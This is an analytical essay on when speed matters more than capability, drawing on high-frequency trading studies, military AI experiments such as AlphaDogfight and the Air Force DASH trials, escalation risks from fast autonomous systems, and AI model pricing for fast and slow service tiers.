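How a company doubles its pace of research could also affect how easily a rival keeps up. If half of research time is waiting, faster coding alone can never quite double the pace, so a company that doubled it this way must have spent less than half its time waiting, and would soon reach a limit of its own. A rival with enough chips and a fast model of ordinary judgement might keep up. If the company doubled its pace by choosing better experiments, the rival would have to match its judgement or spend far more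 on chips, and the gap could keep growing as the leader's judgement improved.

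## Markets and military systems that compete on speed

Some stock traders make money from opportunities that all their main rivals can also see. Better judgement helps very little in these contests, and a few millionths of a second can decide who profits.

### How a race to an old price works

Suppose a dealer offers to sell shares in a fund at $100.00 each. The fund follows the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. In Chicago, the price of contracts tied to the same index rises, which makes each share worth $100.05. The dealer rushes to cancel the old offer, and other firms rush to accept it. The exchange handles messages one at a time, in the order they arrive. If a buyer's message arrives first, the buyer gains five cents a share at the dealer's expense.

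*The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2015) traced these profits to the design of exchanges. In older economic models, traders profit by knowing something that others don't. Here, even if every firm gets the news at the same instant and responds with identical equipment, one of them still profits because the exchange has to process one order first. The paper estimated that one such trade, between S&P 500 contracts in Chicago and a fund that follows the index, was worth about $75 million a year.

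Ordinary market records omit failed orders, so researchers who use them can't see who lost a race. *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2022) uses a fuller London Stock Exchange record of every message to and from traders over 43 days in 2015. It looks for moments when at least two participants tried to take or cancel offers at the same price at almost the same time, and at least one failed.

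The winner of a race to trade was most often five to ten millionths of a second ahead. There were about 537 races a day in the shares of each of Britain's 100 largest listed companies, roughly one a minute, and these made up about a fifth of trading in those shares. The average race was worth about £2. Aquilina and colleagues put the total at £60 million a year in Britain and about $5 billion a year in the world's stock markets. They extrapolated the world figure from one exchange, and their alternative assumptions gave estimates from $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion.

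Six firms won 82% of the races and accounted for 87% of the losses, so the fastest firms were mostly racing one another. In about 4% of races, the winner's message reached the exchange slightly after the first loser's but was processed first because of small random delays in the exchange's computers.

All the serious competitors in these races could already do the task. Aquilina and colleagues looked for opportunities so obvious that taking them was mainly a matter of speed, so their results don't show that speed matters more than judgement in markets generally. They also quote Robert Mercer, who helped run the investment firm Renaissance Technologies, as saying that the firm was right 50.75% of the time. Over 10,000 independent bets of equal size, that small advantage in prediction would give a firm about a 93% chance of being ahead.

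Even when all rivals can do the task, the exchange's rules determine how much speed is worth. Budish, Cramton and Shim proposed that exchanges collect orders for a short period and then match them in an auction. With an auction every tenth of a second, a lead of ten microseconds would help only when news arrived in one particular ten-microsecond part of that period, or about one time in 10,000. Otherwise, the rivals would all be in the same auction and have to compete on price.

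Trading therefore suggests that speed decides a contest when rivals can do the task about equally well and the first to act can take most of the gains.

### The claim that faster decisions win

Military writers often start from the American strategist John Boyd, who described fighting as a loop in which each side observes, orients itself, decides and acts. War Room (2026), a publication of the US Army War College, explains that Boyd thought a side could win by completing this loop faster than its enemy, which would then face new problems before it had dealt with the old ones.

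Influential supporters of this idea include the US war secretary, Pete Hegseth, who wrote in a memo on military AI that "speed wins". Ondrejka (2026) quotes the memo in *In Modern Conflict, Speed Wins. AI Will Help America Win That Race*, an article on the website of Onebrief, which sells military planning software and would benefit if armed forces accepted the idea. In *Decision-Based Artificial Intelligence*, Annett expects differences in both the capability and the speed of decision-making to be decisive, which leaves open what happens when one side is faster and the other is more capable.

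Other military writers think speed is not enough. *Decision Advantage in Cognitive Warfare Part 2*, from INSS, a research institute at the US National Defense University, argues that decisions also have to keep up with a changing situation. A commander who orders a strike in ten seconds using hour-old information may do worse than one who first spends five minutes updating it.

War Room describes another way to win, by predicting the enemy's actions better. A side that correctly predicts an attack a day ahead has much less need to react in seconds. But the system it describes also acts automatically when its prediction passes a confidence level that people set in advance, so it could both predict better and act faster.

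The number of systems a side can field might matter as much as their capability or speed. ScienceBlog's *The next war will be won* summarises a RAND report on cheap military robots. In the past, a side that relied on numbers to overcome better equipment had to spend more in total, but AI might let it field the larger force for less. The report also predicts that AI systems will use large groups of decoys to create confusion. A side that analyses images quickly but can't recognise decoys would choose the wrong targets sooner.

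### Why an AI pilot won its dogfights

Fast reactions seem an obvious advantage in close combat between aircraft. In August 2020, DARPA, a US military research agency, held a competition between AI programs flying simulated F-16 fighters. The winner, Falco, built by a small company called Heron Systems, then faced an experienced F-16 pilot with the call sign Banger. DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020) reports that Falco won all five fights. Banger never fired a shot, according to the Center for Public Integrity's *Machine beats man in air combat simulations*.

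Falco had several advantages besides any difference in reaction time, as Aviation Week's *DARPA: AI's Dogfighting Win Shows Potential For Teaming With Humans* explains:

- It received perfect information about both aircraft, which a pilot in a real fight would not have.
- Its aim was better than a person's. Instead of firing a gun, each side did damage by keeping the other inside a cone one degree wide, so Falco never had to learn when to pull the trigger.
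- It flew very close to its opponent and attacked almost head-on. Air force safety rules forbid this in training, and Banger said that habits learned under those rules made him reluctant to do it.
- It had trained on billions of simulated fights against 102 different AI programs.

The simulation also helped Banger because he sat in an ordinary chair and didn't have to endure the high g-forces of tight turns.

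Falco also beat the other AI programs without the fastest controls. Its lead developer, Benjamin Bell, said that Falco adjusted its controls about ten times a second, while many rivals seemed to adjust theirs 50 times a second. Falco therefore had to plan its path three seconds ahead. Bell thought this made its flying smoother and kept its aim on target when a rival's briefly drifted off.

Bell was estimating his rivals' control rates from the outside, and Falco's training may have mattered more than its smooth flying. But all the finalists could fly and shoot, so the result suggests that speed doesn't always decide the outcome between rivals with the same basic abilities. They also have to be about equally good at the task. AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft II program, likewise became weaker when its developers let it act more often.

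Ten adjustments a second is still faster than a person can respond to something unexpected, so speed may well have helped against Banger. DARPA would have had to slow Falco's reactions to a human level and repeat the fights to find out how much. Without that test, the result is better evidence for precise control and perfect information than for speed, and it applies only to a simplified fight between two planes.

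### Battle plans in eight seconds

A staff planning an air strike has more time than a pilot in a dogfight but many more things to consider. In 2025, the US Air Force tested AI tools against people in a series of planning experiments called DASH. In the second experiment, people wrote three attack plans in about 16 minutes, while AI tools wrote ten in about eight seconds, roughly 400 times the rate. According to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), Major General Robert Claude said some of the AI plans wouldn't have worked. The mistakes were subtle, such as not accounting for which sensors suit the weather.

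The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* is more favourable, reporting that the software was as accurate as people. Both accounts could be true, since people also write plans that don't work. The Air Force also says that two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. If an officer needed one minute to check each solution, checking one company's output would take more than 100 hours. Most of the solutions would be wasted unless the officer had a much faster way to check them.

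In the third experiment, the best AI tool was also more accurate than people. *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, an official Air Force article by Henley, reports that 97% of the best tool's plans were workable, compared with 48% of the plans people wrote. People took about 19 minutes, while the AI tools took less than a minute. If those figures are right, a commander should prefer the best tool even if it takes as long as the staff.

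The comparison favors AI because it sets the best of several tools against the typical human result. One officer who took part described some of the AI plans as "about 80% solutions". The simulation couldn't fully include weather, which was part of the general's example of a mistake, so people had to announce effects such as airfield closures themselves. Nobody tested either set of plans in battle, and Henley doesn't explain how the Air Force decided which plans were workable.

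### When speed leads to a war nobody wanted

Fast decisions may make it harder to avoid a war, which can matter more than winning one. RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020) describes a war game in which the speed of autonomous systems led to escalation the players hadn't intended. Players sometimes gave their machines more or less freedom to show resolve. RAND warned that machines would probably be worse than people at understanding such signals, especially signals that the other side wanted to de-escalate.

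If each side takes an hour to answer the other's last move, ten moves take ten hours, which gives leaders time to contact each other. If machines answer in five seconds, the same ten moves take less than a minute, and the leaders may not know that a fight has begun.

This is the clearest exception to the pattern in trading. Speed had a large effect on the outcome, but it didn't give the faster side an advantage. A single exploratory game can't establish how often this would happen in a real crisis, but it shows a danger that two equally fast sides would still face and that a test of who shoots first would miss.

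A state can't necessarily avoid the danger by slowing down unilaterally. If an enemy can destroy its forces before a person has time to respond, the state has a strong reason to let its machines respond instead. Forces that could survive the first attack would make waiting safer, much as an auction gives slower traders time to compete.

### What AI developers charge for speed

Some AI developers now sell the same model at several speeds, so their prices allow a rough comparison between speed and capability. OpenAI's developer page *GPT-6 Astra* offers the model at half the standard price for slower processing and at double the standard price in Fast mode. OpenAI also lists two cheaper models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna.

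| Model and service | Price per million tokens of output |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna, standard | $0.50 |
| GPT-6 Sol, standard | $10 |
| GPT-6 Astra, Batch or Flex (slower) | $25 |
| GPT-6 Astra, standard | $50 |
| GPT-6 Astra, Fast mode | $100 |

Astra costs five times as much as Sol, while the fast version of Astra costs only twice as much as the standard one. OpenAI's *Fast mode for API Customers* advertises up to 2.5 times the speed for GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model. Similarly, in a later OpenAI price list, GPT-6.2 Astra costs four times as much as GPT-6.2 Sol for the same service. Customers who can wait up to two hours get 30% off the standard price, and those who can wait eight hours get 40% off.

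Anthropic's fast mode for Claude Opus 4.6 cost up to six times the standard price for 2.5 times the speed, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new Claude Fast Mode trades your wallet for speed*. The company recommended it for work such as live debugging, where a person is waiting, and the standard service for long tasks the model does alone. Vercel's *Claude Opus 5 (Fast)*, a reseller's page, lists the fast version of a newer model at $50 per million output tokens, a third of the fast Opus 4.6 price.

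Developers also sell speed by offering faster but weaker models, as OpenAI did with Codex-Spark. Customers who choose one give up some capability, whereas Fast mode only costs more money.

In OpenAI's 2026 prices, the premium for capability is larger than the premium for speed. This is only weak evidence that customers value capability more, because prices also depend on what each service costs to run. The two premiums are also hard to compare, since nobody knows how much extra speed is comparable to the step from Sol to Astra. And the prices don't show how many people buy each service. For the price of one answer from Astra in Fast mode, a customer could buy ten of the same length from Sol or 200 from Luna, which could be better if the customer has a good verifier.

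### Forgiving and fragile tasks

*The Task Frontier Race*, a draft economics paper from June 2026, tries to explain when customers will pay for the most capable model. It has no named author, and nothing indicates that a journal or other economists have reviewed it. Its website advertises 78 successful mathematical checks, but those can't show that its assumptions are true. The argument is still worth considering.

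*The Task Frontier Race* (2026) classifies tasks by how many sequential steps they require and how fragile they are. A task is more fragile when there is less chance to notice, correct or undo a mistake. Coding can be long but forgiving, because a programmer can run tests and try again. Choosing a dose of medicine is short but fragile, and designing a new drug is both long and fragile.

In the paper's basic model, a system needs enough ability on both counts:

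chance of success = chance of handling the length × chance of handling the fragility

A more detailed version shows how retries make a task forgiving. The table applies its formula to a system that needs a 90% chance of finishing the whole task, assuming that the system notices every mistake and that each try is independent.

| Tries allowed per step | Accuracy needed per try, 20 steps | Accuracy needed per try, 100 steps |
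|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.5% | 99.9% |
| 2 | 93% | 97% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% |
| 6 | 58% | 68% |

Speed can therefore replace some accuracy on forgiving tasks, but not on fragile ones that allow only one try.

The choice between a cheap model and the best one depends on how much the higher success rate is worth. Suppose the cheap model costs $1 per task and succeeds 80% of the time, while the best costs $10 and succeeds 90% of the time. If a success is worth $50, the best model's extra ten percentage points are worth $5, less than the extra $9 it costs. If a success is worth $1,000, those points are worth $100, far more than the extra $9. Cheap imitators should therefore do well at forgiving tasks, while the most capable models should keep their higher prices for fragile ones.

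List prices can't be used to test this prediction, because OpenAI charges the same rate for Astra whether a customer uses it to write advertisements or to check medical doses. Cyber tests by the UK AI Security Institute provide evidence against a related prediction, that cheaper models should catch up fastest on long tasks where mistakes do little harm. A leading open model lagged further behind on long simulated attacks than on short tasks, even though the simulations didn't penalize mistakes. This is too little evidence to refute the economic model, but retries evidently don't make up for everything a weaker system lacks on long tasks.

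The model also doesn't account separately for deadlines. *The Task Frontier Race* classes driving as a short, unforgiving task, the kind for which it predicts reliability will matter most. A larger AI model can make a driver more reliable, but it will usually be slower, and its accuracy is useless if it takes ten seconds to recognise a pedestrian. A driver must react fast enough to do the task at all, so on some fragile tasks speed is part of the capability threshold.
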